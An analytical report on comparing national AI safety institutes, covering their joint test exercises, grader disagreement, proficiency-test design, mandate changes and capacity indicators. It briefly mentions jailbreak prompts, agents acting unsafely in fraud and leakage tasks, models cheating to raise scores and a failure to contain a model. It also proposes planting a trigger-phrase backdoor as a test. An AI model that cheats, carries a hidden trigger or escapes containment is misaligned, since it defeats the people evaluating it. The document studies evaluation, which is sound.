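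Singapore's first mathematics score was more than six points below the American one, although both teams had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The three institutes shared their code and logs and traced the gap to differences in how their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text and in the limits they had set on the length of its reasoning. Assuming Singapore ran the full set of questions, E between its score and the American one fell from about 3.3 to 0.1 after the correction. E between the British and American scores is about 1.0, which is at the threshold.

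The correction was useful, but a proficiency test would have recorded the uncorrected 89.9. Singapore found the problem because it could see how its partners' results differed. An institute working alone on an unreleased model has no partner results to check against.

On SQuAD2.0, the British and American scores give an E of about 9.4, a very large disagreement. The institutes had deliberately written their prompts differently to see the effect. The American team asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time refining detailed instructions. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions without step-by-step reasoning, and Singapore added four examples. The nine-point gap mostly reflects this difference in prompts, so it is weak evidence about the skill of the British testers, who might well have matched the American score if they had tried to.

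Only the US institute ran the remaining benchmark, a set of general-knowledge questions in 14 languages. Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

### Ten languages, February 2025

Singapore and Japan led the main part of the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards still work in languages other than English. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Another AI model graded the answers, and reviewers from the member institutes checked the grades. On average, the reviewers judged 85 per cent of one model's answers acceptable and 74 per cent of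 the other's.

Translation changed some questions. An English prompt asked for help to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for "copy", which made the request look less suspicious. Differences in national law also mattered. One prompt tested whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but Canada's reviewers, who were judging the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016.

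Results also varied with the grader. A French and an English reviewer saw similar answers about disabling copyright protection, but only the French reviewer thought they were detailed enough to act on. The automatic grader disagreed with the human reviewers in 18.9 per cent of Japanese cases and 15.0 per cent of Telugu cases, but in less than 5 per cent of cases in four other languages. In one set of 400 Japanese answers, it passed 40 of the 81 that people had found unacceptable and rejected none that they had found acceptable.

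Vij and colleagues attribute over 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote. That is reassuring, but most languages had few reviewers and Telugu had only one, so a gap between two languages could still partly reflect the habits of two national teams. According to the Japanese team, reviewers could also see which model had written an answer and the automatic grader's assessment of it. The team recommended hiding both in future.

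Japan repeated the tests in Japanese and Australia repeated them in Mandarin, with the same settings but slightly different computing set-ups. This was the closest the exercise came to an interlaboratory comparison, though the headline figures are based on Singapore's runs.

The UK led a smaller strand on hacking. It ran Mistral Large on Cybench and on a benchmark that France had built, with ten attempts at each task, while Japan and South Korea supplied translations. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that agreeing all the prompts at the start saved time compared with the Llama exercise, which is probably true. But only the UK ran the tests, so the results could not show whether another institute would have got the same scores.

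### Agents, July 2025

The third exercise was the Network's largest and tested AI agents. The United States did not take part. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led another on hacking (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*).

For the fraud and leakage strand, Singapore gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. One agent behaved safely in about 46 per cent of cases on average and the other in 23 per cent. Two AI models graded the results and disagreed with the human reviewers more than the single grader had in the previous exercise, by 15 to 36 per cent for one and 23 to 41 per cent for the other, depending on the language.

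Members now had to translate computer code as well as text. Sometimes a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool the agent needed, and the tool failed. Such failures can make a model look safe. Canada's reviewers noticed that both agents often started a harmful task in Farsi but only partly finished it, and concluded that the agents were less capable in Farsi rather than more cautious. An institute that counted only completed harmful tasks would have mistaken this for safer behavior.

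France ran its own variations, trying a different model and a simpler prompt for the grader. South Korea varied the model's size and temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, and ran each version five times. These variations are good evidence that both institutes could run a test, but their scores can't be used to check Singapore's because they changed the conditions.

In the hacking strand, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia all tested two open models on Cybench and InterCode, an easier set of 79 challenges. They agreed to start with ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the same tools and temperature. Each then varied something different. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) presents the office's role as a sign of its technical expertise, and running agent evaluations is indeed more demanding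 than commenting on them.

Three institutes started from the same baseline, so the members had most of what they needed for an interlaboratory comparison. But the main analysis sorts the results by model, benchmark and setting. Its statistical model has terms for the token limit, tools, prompts and temperature, but none for the institute that ran the test. Adding one would have given a direct estimate of how much the results depended on which institute ran the test.

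The results show that such an estimate would have to account for the choice of benchmark and for variation between attempts. One model solved 67.5 per cent of InterCode at the baseline and 10.5 per cent of Cybench, so the choice of benchmark had a far larger effect than anything else. Each model solved about half of the InterCode tasks on some attempts but not others (49 per cent for one model and 57 per cent for the other). Two careful institutes that each ran a single attempt would therefore disagree on many tasks by chance. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

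The shared test environment also had faults. The instructions for one task referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such technical faults in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. Institutes that use the same faulty task will agree on a score that is too low.

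### From joint tests to shared guidance

In December 2025 the Network took its present name, dropping the word "safety", with the UK as coordinator for 2026. UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025) describes the change as a sign of the Network's new priority. CAISI, the US centre, hosted a meeting of members in San Diego that month. In its account of the meeting, it promised to keep advocating for "U.S. interests" and high-quality measurement science in the Network.

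According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members agreed that evaluators should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work and should include estimates of uncertainty. These principles would make future comparisons easier. Members did not agree on how flexible a standard report template should be, or on how much to share about dangerous capabilities. Their first guidance document followed at a meeting in Seoul in 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance should make evaluations more comparable and that the next subject will be agents.

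The Network had published no further joint exercise by October 2026, but smaller groups have continued. Singapore and South Korea tested whether agents leak data during ordinary office and customer-service work. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* traces this question to the 2025 exercise on agents. Singapore AISI reports that, across 12 tasks, agents sometimes finished the job correctly but still mishandled the data.

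The British and American institutes have also kept working together, most recently on Kimi K3 in July 2026. Their separate tests of GLM-5.2 are better evidence that they are comparable, because the tests used different tasks and gave the same result for hacking. Shared software settings or mistakes in the tasks would not easily explain this agreement. But it covers only one model and one kind of risk, and both institutes had the model's weights.

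### What transfers badly to AI

A laboratory that weighs a reference object can compare its answer with a value established by better instruments, but nobody knows a model's true ability at hacking. When physical laboratories lack a reference value, organisers sometimes use the average of the participants' results. This would work badly for AI. The average SQuAD2.0 score in the Llama exercise was 77.8, so the American team's 82.7 would appear to be an error. If the aim was to find the most the model could do, the American result was the best of the three. Poor elicitation only pushes scores down, so the highest valid score is usually the most informative. The score has to be valid because a model can raise its score by cheating.

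The model may also change between one institute's run and the next, because a developer can update a closed model without changing its name. Open weights mostly solve this problem, since every institute can confirm that it has the same file, though institutes may still host the model differently.

Test tasks also become less reliable over time, because a hacking task that has appeared online may turn up in the next model's training data. Laboratory comparisons avoid this problem because each laboratory can receive a fresh sample of the same material every year. Organisers of joint AI tests would need new tasks for every round, and someone would have to show that they were about as hard as the old ones.

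The most awkward difference between weighing an object and evaluating a model is that the evaluation's result depends on how hard the tester tries. A joint test can fix the prompts, tools and token limit, in which case agreement shows that both institutes can follow a procedure accurately. It can also leave these choices open, so that the scores reflect how well each institute draws out a model's ability, which is closer to what governments need to know. The Network's second exercise mostly took the first approach. A good proficiency test would do both, on separate sets of tasks, because a gap in the open part is much easier to interpret if the same institutes agreed in the fixed part.

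### Who tested and who took part

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published records of all three exercises to classify what each member did. The roles vary widely.

| Member | Llama, 2024 | Languages, early 2025 | Agents, mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | led and ran tests | led and ran tests | led and ran tests |
| UK | led and ran tests | led and ran hacking tests | led and ran hacking tests |
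| US | led and ran tests | advised on hacking analysis | absent |
| Japan | not recorded | co-led, ran own tests | translated, reviewed |
| Australia | not recorded | ran own tests | ran hacking tests |
| France | not recorded | supplied a benchmark, reviewed | ran own variations |
| South Korea | not recorded | translated, reviewed | ran own variations |
| EU AI Office | not recorded | joined discussions | ran hacking tests |
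| Canada | not recorded | translated, reviewed | translated, reviewed |
| Kenya | not recorded | reviewed | wrote new tasks, reviewed |

All ten members have taken part in international testing of AI models, but only Singapore and the UK ran tests in every exercise, and the records show no model runs by Canada or Kenya. India, which is not a member, does not appear in the records, although the agent exercise included Hindi and Telugu. Singapore's institute handled the Hindi testing.

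Even running tests does not prove an institute's own ability. Australia ran tests in both 2025 exercises, months before its government announced an institute. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) credits researchers from five outside organisations, including the national science agency's Data61 and a private security firm, for the language exercise. This is evidence that Australia had people who could do the work, but it does not show whether the new institute can call on them at short notice.

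Adan and colleagues focus mainly on who controls an evaluation. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud and phishing for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. In their view, taking part this way does not give an institute the means to choose, run and publish its own tests. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand.

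A role in a joint exercise can also understate what a member can do. Members may have divided the work for convenience, and Adan and colleagues note that the records don't show whether an institute chose not to run models or couldn't. The lead institutes may also have described their own work in more detail than other members'. Canada's reviewers showed in their explanation of the Farsi results that they understood agent testing well. The fairest entry for Canada and Kenya under "can run a model evaluation" is "not shown".

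### What a blind proficiency test would need

A blind test would need an organiser that is not taking part. The UK would be a poor choice because it coordinates the Network and would be among the strongest entrants. The organiser would send every institute the same frozen model and a set of unpublished tasks on the same day, with the same deadline. Institutes would submit their results, logs and margins of error before seeing anyone else's, and any later corrections would appear next to the original answers.

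A joint test can need hundreds of tasks. If scores are around 40 per cent and each institute makes one attempt per task, the organiser needs about 190 tasks for a ten-point gap to give an E of 1, and about 770 for a five-point gap. Repeated attempts and paired comparison would lower these numbers, particularly if the institutes mostly succeed on the same tasks. For a single round, writing about 200 good new tasks would probably cost more than running them.

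Organisers could partly make up for the lack of a reference value by planting a flaw for the testers to find. For example, they could train an open model to give subtly false answers whenever a particular phrase appears, and score each institute on whether it discovers the behaviour. They should also include an unaltered model, because an institute that reports a hidden flaw in every model would otherwise get full marks. A planted flaw is only a stand-in for the dangers that governments worry about, and testers who know that there may be a flaw will look harder than usual.

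The results would be useful for comparing capacity only if each institute also recorded the staff hours and tokens it used and said which work its own employees did. An institute whose four employees find the flaw in three days has shown a different capacity from one that hires a contractor for a month.

Governments may not want to enter a test that could publicly rank them last. Physical laboratories have the same concern, so organisers often publish results under code numbers, and each laboratory knows only its own. An institute could then learn that it had missed something four others found, and fix the problem without publicity. Outsiders would see how widely the institutes' results vary, but not which institute did badly, unless a government chose to reveal its own number.

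## How changes of mandate, leadership and independence break comparisons over time

The US centre received $10 million in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026. In between, it got a new name, new aims and several new leaders, and the White House restricted what it could publish. The budget figures don't reflect any of these changes. An institute can change so much in two years that its old and new figures refer to different work.

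### The British change from safety to security

Security was part of the UK institute's job from the start. In its 2023 introduction to the institute, the UK government argued that only governments could test for national security dangers, because such tests require very sensitive knowledge.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the "Safety" in the UK institute's name would become "Security". Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the change in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which other programmes in his ministry would handle. It gained a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, and was also told to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed".

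Kyle kept the older worry that a model might cause harm without any malicious user, and his letter ends by arguing that the government must not ignore it. The institute also continued some of its work on society. Its Trends Report of December 2025 covered effects on society, and in June 2026 AISI released RealityTest, a benchmark of whether AI systems disclose their identity when people ask. The new name is therefore a poor guide to what the institute stopped doing, and much less useful than Kyle's letter.

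The institute's leadership changed in September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would step back from two full-time roles, as the institute's chief technology officer and as the prime minister's adviser on AI, because of personal circumstances. As vice-chair she gives strategic advice while holding a part-time fellowship at Stanford. A list of the institute's senior people would still include her, although she probably spends much less time working for it. The announcement promised a new adviser for the prime minister but did not name a new chief technology officer.

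On 29 November the institute's two directors wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages to a committee of MPs the next day, according to a transcript that Byrne (2026) published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. In the first, the directors write that companies now use AI to build their next models and that there is evidence this is speeding up development. They say it is highly uncertain how far this will go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. In the second, they warn, again with high uncertainty, that AI may be on course to improve faster than people's ability to "oversee and control" it.

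Most people would call that a safety concern, and AISI raised it 21 months after dropping the word "safety" from its name. AISI also runs relevant tests, which measure how well models do on simplified versions of AI research and of copying themselves to other computers.

The government gave the institute more work on the day it published the letter. The institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to AI companies that want independent evaluation. Unless the institute hires more people, these jobs will take time from testing new models. If it tests fewer models in 2027, the cause may be its wider mandate rather than a weaker team.

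### The American changes

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced the first renaming of the American institute on 3 June 2025, and described the new centre as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". According to the statement, as quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), the centre's evaluations would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also look into foreign influence through adversaries' AI systems. The centre became industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. In a passage quoted by CIO Dive, Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations".

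MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That is a fair description of the hacking and weapons tests, which the centre still runs, but it fits the published reports less well. The two joint reports of 2024 covered American models, and the later ones covered Chinese models. The centre kept testing American models under its access agreements, so its work changed less than its published reports suggest. But an analyst who has only those reports would be comparing tests of American models with tests of Chinese ones.

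The centre's leadership has been unstable since April 2026. The Commerce Department first picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) reports that the department then chose Chris Fall while Burns was still being onboarded, and that an official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days over his ties to Anthropic.

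Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a research non-profit, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. He resigned after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department confirmed the resignation on 20 July and that an official said the appointment had always been temporary. Arvind Raman, director of NIST for three weeks, took over as acting director. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none 111 days later, on 8 November.

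The centre has had two or three leaders since April, depending on whether Burns is counted. The changes had no obvious immediate effect on testing, since the joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out three days after the department confirmed Fall's resignation. Test suites and trained staff usually remain for at least a few months after a director leaves. A long vacancy is more likely to hurt recruitment, negotiations with developers and the case for a larger budget, and any damage there would take longer to appear in the figures.

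The second renaming looks different from the first because it was part of a government-wide change of vocabulary. DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications*, describe a cable that applied the president's preferred term to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records. No change to the centre's tests was announced with its new name. An analyst should record the new name as an alias and continue the series.

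Names still cause practical problems. NIST's general web page on AI dates from 2017 but is now titled *Super intelligence*, so a search for the old term may miss it. According to Roll Call, H.R. 9363, the House bill that would put the centre into law, would rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. That would bring back the initials CAISI, but the S would stand for a different word. Canada's institute uses the same initials.

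### Reporting to the White House

In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried, relies on two former government officials who spoke anonymously to protect current staff. It fits an earlier Reuters report, citing The Information, that two White House officials were invited in about April to co-manage the centre. They are Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

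Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". The June restrictions on publication strengthen this worry, because outsiders can no longer compare most of the centre's findings with what officials say about them. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names Cairncross, who helps manage the centre, among the officials who gave that order. The Standing is a little-known news tracker, so this needs confirmation.

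Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. They have a point about prominence. The June executive order on testing frontier models did not mention the centre, and a White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed the need to move the centre's leaders closer to where decisions on AI are made. The argument about money is weaker so far. The administration had already asked for a larger budget by June, months before the reported request to staff, and the centre's allocation was still $10 million in November.

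The centre was never strongly independent, since it belongs to a department whose head the president appoints. The British institute is close to its head of government too. Until September its chief technology officer was also the prime minister's adviser, and Burnham asked the institute to publish the directors' letter. The difference is that the British arrangements are public and the institute has kept publishing, including a report on its own failure to contain a model in July. The letter is only modest evidence of independence, because its warning supports a prime minister who had already promised to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. A published finding that embarrassed him would be much stronger evidence.

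### How a flat budget can hide a change of work

Suppose an institute has $10 million in both 2024 and 2026 but gets a new mandate in 2025. It might spend the money differently in 2026.

| Work | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking and weapons tests of domestic models | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Tests of societal harm | $3.0 million | none |
| Tests of foreign models | $1.0 million | $3.5 million |
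| Support for industry | $1.0 million | $1.5 million |
| Standards | $1.0 million | $1.0 million |
| Total | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |

The total was flat, and so was spending on hacking and weapons tests of domestic models. But the total does not show that work on societal harm ended and that spending on foreign models rose by 250 per cent. Staff totals can mislead in the same way, because the headcount stays the same when three hackers replace three social scientists.

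Statisticians use the term "break in series" for a point where the meaning of a figure changes. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, marks these points with a small "b" so that readers don't mistake the effect of a new definition for a real rise or fall. Analysts of AI safety institutes could do the same, and record the institute's name, aims and reporting line at the time with each figure.

Some breaks can be repaired. If an institute changes how it counts evaluations, it can keep both counts for one year and use the ratio between them to convert the older figures:

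converted figure = old figure × (new count in the overlap year ÷ old count in the overlap year)

For example, an institute that used to count every benchmark separately might start counting each model once. If its 2025 work comes to 60 evaluations by the old method and 12 by the new one, the ratio is 0.2, and the 45 evaluations it reported for 2024 become about 9. This assumes that the number of benchmarks per model was similar in both years. The same adjustment can't correct for a change of purpose, because bias tests can't be converted into hacking tests.

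| Date | Institute | Change | Where the break falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK | bias and free speech out, criminal misuse in | tests and spending by subject |
| June 2025 | US | focus on "demonstrable risks", foreign systems and contact with industry | tests and spending by subject |
| January 2026 | South Korea | statutory basis | legal status |
| June 2026 | US | limits on publication | published reports |
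| by October 2026 | US | second renaming | none |
| by November 2026 | US | informal reporting to the White House | independence |
| November 2026 | UK | work on international standards and help for other countries | staff time spent on testing |

The problem with Australia's series is where to start it. Australian researchers ran models in the 2025 joint exercises before the institute existed, so a series that began with the institute would wrongly show Australian testing rising from zero. By May 2026 the institute was established enough for AISI to announce a closer partnership with it.

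Mandates can also change without any announcement. Japan's government had said its institute would do no research and development, yet by February 2025 the institute was running its own tests in the Network's exercise on languages. Anyone comparing institutes by founding date and official description would miss this change.

Comparing by risk area avoids many of these problems. Hacking, chemical weapons and biological weapons were on both the British and the American lists after the 2025 changes, so a comparison limited to those areas is fairly reliable. Criminal misuse needs a separate row, with a new British series starting in February 2025. Loss of control should also have its own row, because the British institute tests for it and the American aims of June 2025 don't name it, although their wording ("such as") could include it. Within each area, an analyst still has to check that the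 token limits and the difficulty of the tasks stayed similar.

### Whether independence is part of capacity

If capacity means what an institute could find out about a model in a given time, independence looks like a separate quality. A model's score on a hacking test doesn't depend on who reads the report. The National Security Agency may be very good at such tests, but nobody would call it independent of the government. If one score combined the two qualities, a skilled but obedient institute could get the same mark as an honest but weak one, and a government deciding whom to rely on needs to tell them apart.

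The case for including independence is that political control can limit what testers find out, as well as what they publish. If officials can forbid a subject, the institute can't answer questions about it, however good its staff are. The propaganda results missing from the US centre's reports on Chinese models are a possible example. The centre has lost capacity in that area if it no longer runs those tests, but only openness if it runs them and keeps the results secret. Pressure can also lead a tester who expects trouble over a bad result to stop looking a little early. That would lower the quality of elicitation, and the report wouldn't show it.

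The best solution is to keep independence in its own column and to count any test an institute is forbidden to run as lost capacity. The column should record facts that outsiders could in principle check: who chooses the models, who can stop a test, who can change the wording of a report, who decides on publication, and who can dismiss the director. For most institutes, several of these entries would be "unknown".

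It should also treat independence from government and independence from companies separately, because protecting one can damage the other. The removal of Burns could be seen as a safeguard against a developer's influence or as political interference in a technical appointment, and the public accounts don't settle which it was. In Britain, the chair of the House of Commons science committee objected in September 2026 that Matt Clifford, who chairs the research funder ARIA and used to advise the prime minister on AI, had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic and meant to keep his public post. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". ARIA is separate from the institute, but a broad count of British capacity might include it.

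### What a founding statute would change

Ministers could change the aims of the British and American institutes by announcement, because no founding statute fixed them. Kyle did it with a speech and a letter, and Lutnick with a press statement. If a statute set out an institute's tasks, a later government would have to go back to the legislature before removing one. Breaks would also be easier to date, because a change in the law is dated and written down, unlike an informal request to report to another office.

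The protection a statute gives depends on its terms. H.R. 9363 would put the US centre into law, but that would not by itself stop a president from replacing its director or asking its staff for private briefings. To prevent this, Congress would have to add provisions such as a fixed term for the director or a duty to publish results unless there is a stated reason not to.

A statute can also lock in a weakness. H.R. 9363 would cap the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, offered an amendment to remove the cap, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right number, according to Roll Call. He is also drafting a broader bill that would put the centre in statute and limit many state AI laws, so the centre's legal status could depend on a much more contentious debate.

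## Comparing whole institutes

Only the British and American institutes have public figures for most indicators, and even those two often count different things. In the table below, "none known" means no public figure was known in early December 2026, and "not published" means a government mentions the item without giving a number.

| | UK | US | Japan | Canada | EU | Singapore | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
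| Budget | £60m a year, planned (2026/27) | $10m a year, ceiling (fiscal 2026) | none known | C$10m a year, five-year average (2024) | €46.5m, set-up of whole office (2024) | S$50m, wider research centre (2022) | none known |
| Technical staff | over 100 (July 2026) | about 15 FTE, estimate (2027 base) | none known | none known | about 50 expected, all staff of safety unit (late 2024) | none known | none known |
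| Developers with access agreements | not published (July 2026) | 5 (May 2026) | 1, for cooperation (October 2025) | none known | none known | none known | none known |
| Tokens per attempt in one hacking test | 50m (March 2026) | 1m, weighted (April 2026) | none known | none known | 2.5m (July 2025) | none known | none known |
| Testing output | over 30 models (October 2025) | over 40 evaluations (May 2026) | none known | none known | none known | none known | none known |
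| Joint exercises in which it ran models, of three (2024–25) | 3 | 1 | 1 | none recorded | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Legal power to demand a model (December 2026) | no | no | no | no | yes | no | no |

Only the last two rows are complete. In the first five, six of the 25 cells for institutes other than the British and American ones contain a figure. Two of those six figures are old start-up sums, which don't measure testing in any particular year.

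### Which pairs are comparable

The British and American budgets each cover one year and one institute, so the ratio of eight to one is meaningful, at least until the Treasury says when the extra £120 million will arrive. Canada's average includes grants to academics, so it shows only that the country's government testers have less than about US$7 million a year, and therefore less than the American centre. The European and Singaporean sums aren't comparable with anything else in the row.

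Britain's institute has roughly seven times as many staff as the American one. The European figure is a forecast that CSIS based on private conversations in 2024, and it covers everyone in the safety unit. It is best compared with the same paper's figure of 20 to 30 people at each of the more established institutes. The Commission was therefore planning a unit about twice their size. Even this comparison is rough, since Araujo and colleagues counted around a dozen people at the American institute in autumn 2024.

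When figures come from different years, the gap between them can easily be mistaken for a difference between countries. CSIS found "strong similarities in funding and staff size" among the established institutes in late 2024, with most budgets near $10 million and Britain, at about £50 million, the main exception. Britain's technical staff has since passed 100, but that 2026 figure isn't directly comparable with the EU's 50, which was a plan from 2024.

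The institutes can't be compared by their number of access agreements. DSIT reports agreements with "the major frontier developers" but doesn't list them. The depth of the British and American institutes' access can be compared in one case, their 2025 work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards, because both companies described what they gave the testers. The EU's legal power belongs in a separate row because it is a right to ask for a model, and nobody outside the Commission knows whether the office has used it.

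The 50-to-1 ratio in the token row does not reflect a gap in capacity, since the UK institute itself used 2.5 million tokens per attempt in a study published in July 2026. The row is more useful for finding tests that two institutes ran under the same conditions. The UK institute and the EU AI Office ran such tests in the joint exercise of July 2025, so those two are directly comparable only on hacking tests of open models.

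The institutes report their testing totals in different units, but the British and American results for GLM-5.2 are comparable, and they agree on hacking. Singapore and Britain have each run models in every joint exercise, so they are comparable as organisers of international tests. Japan, South Korea and the EU each have a 1 in that row, but for different work. Japan's work is closest to Singapore's, because Japan repeated Singapore's safety tests in Japanese with the same settings.

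### Why the indicators do not add up

An institute needs models, people and money for computing at the same time, and whichever runs out first limits the number of models it can test:

N = min(models received, tester-weeks available ÷ tester-weeks per model, computing budget ÷ cost per model)

Suppose an institute receives 12 unreleased models a year and has a computing budget large enough to test 30. It has four testers who each work 40 weeks a year, and a proper evaluation takes 20 tester-weeks, so its staff can test 8 models. Doubling the computing budget would not raise that number. Hiring four more testers would raise the staff limit to 16, but the institute would still test only 12 models because that is all it receives. The first two new testers would each add two models a year and the other two would add none, so a score that gives a fixed number of points per tester would be wrong.

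Money can buy computing power immediately and staff within months, but it can't buy access that a developer or its government refuses to give. Stan reports that in September Anthropic at first offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. The £120 million that Britain promised its institute in October would not have changed that, even if it had arrived in August. Access is also useless without staff. If a developer gave an institute every new model 30 days early but nobody was free to test them, the government would learn nothing.

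Adding up scores hides a weakness in one area. Suppose an analyst marks two invented institutes out of ten for money, staff and access. East gets 9, 9 and 1, and West gets 6, 6 and 6. East has the higher total, 19 to 18. A weakest-link rule, which takes the lowest of the three marks, puts West ahead, 6 to 1. The weakest-link ranking is more sensible for testing unreleased closed models, because East has good staff but almost no access to the models they would test.

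But the weakest-link rule can be too harsh. An institute with marks of 2, 2 and 2 would also beat East, although East could study open models far better. Multiplying the marks and taking the cube root gives a more reasonable order, with West at 6, East at 4.3 and the third institute at 2. The United Nations has combined the parts of its Human Development Index this way since 2010, so that a very low score on one part is harder to offset with high scores on the others.

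How much access matters depends on the question, whichever formula is used. Anyone can download DeepSeek V4, so the access mark is irrelevant to a test of that model, and East beats West by 9 to 6 even on the weakest-link rule. The marks are also partly arbitrary. Somebody has to decide how many testers are worth one agreement with a developer, and East's lead in the sum disappears if that person gives East's staff 8 instead of 9.

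### Profiles by task

A better way to compare whole institutes is to list specific tasks and record which institutes have shown they can do them. For example, "can test an unreleased model for cyber risk within two weeks" specifies the kind of model, the risk and the time, and would be complete if it also stated the depth of testing, whereas "can test frontier models" is too vague to check.

The evidence already public fills in a short profile for the seven institutes:

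| Task | Shown | Partly shown |
|---|---|---|
| Test an open model for hacking ability within two weeks | UK and US (Kimi K3, July 2026) | EU (ran such tests in July 2025, time taken unknown) |
| Test an unreleased model for cyber risk within two weeks | none | UK and US (have tested unreleased models since 2024, time taken not published) |
| Measure how far a model helps novices plan laboratory work with viruses | UK (2025) | none known |
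| Test a model's safeguards in an Asian language | Singapore and Japan (February 2025) | South Korea (translated prompts and reviewed answers, February 2025) |

An institute's absence from a row means that it hasn't publicly shown the ability. It may still have it.

Ministers probably care most about the second row, which no institute has fully demonstrated in public. The UK institute very likely can do it, since its 2024 pilot planned one to two weeks for automated tests with quality checks, but a dated record of a real test would be better evidence than a plan. Once a model is released, the institute could settle the question by publishing two dates for it.

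Evidence that an institute can do a task should expire, because models and testers both change. With a 12-month limit, all the evidence in the language row would already have expired, and Singapore and Japan would need to cite newer work. This would annoy institutes that did good work two years ago, but without a limit, a team that has since lost its specialists would keep its credit indefinitely.

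There is still a reasonable case for a single score. A finance minister may spend only ten minutes on the subject, and one number that has fallen since last year is hard to ignore. With a 20-row profile, every government can quote the row in which it does best. If careful analysts refuse to rank institutes, less careful ones will, probably by budget.

A fixed list of tasks partly addresses this, because governments can't choose the rows after seeing the results. Anyone who needs a number can count the tasks shown. In the table above, Britain has two, and the United States, Singapore and Japan have one each. This count is better than a sum of inputs because it adds up finished work. But it puts the American centre level with Japan's institute, which would badly mislead someone looking for help with a hacking test or a test in Japanese. The count is tolerable as a headline as long as the rows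 are printed underneath it, since only the rows are useful for deciding which institute to rely on.

### Specialisation or full national ability

Most smaller institutes will never fill every row, and people disagree about whether they should try. CSIS advised the International Network in 2024 to use each member's "comparative advantages in expertise, capacity, and funding". More mature institutes, such as those of the United States, Britain and Singapore, would take on larger responsibilities, and others, such as Kenya and Australia, would contribute in more specialised ways. CSIS warned that if every member led its own project, the Network could lose time and focus, and some institutes would face pressure to contribute before they were ready.

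The language tests are the best example of specialisation working, since Britain gains more from reading its Asian partners' results than from hiring its own Korean speakers. Duplicated tests also waste the scarcest resource, which is people who can read the logs. Running the UK institute's hacking suite costs at most about $21,000 per model in tokens, so seven countries could all afford to run it, but they would have more trouble finding seven teams with that skill.

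Cavanaugh and Camilleri give similar advice to Britain's institute, the largest. They say it should avoid overstretching its technical staff and concentrate on work where it adds something unique. They also argue that it can act as an honest broker because it doesn't belong to either AI superpower.

CSIS has a stake in this advice. Its paper, which Microsoft funded, also argues that the United States should aspire to lead the Network, and that members should have a say in proportion to what they contribute. Giving the central work to the biggest institutes would suit that aim. The advice may still be right, and CSIS did say that roles could shift as institutes mature. Australia's role soon did, and by July 2025 its researchers were running hacking tests in the Network's third exercise.

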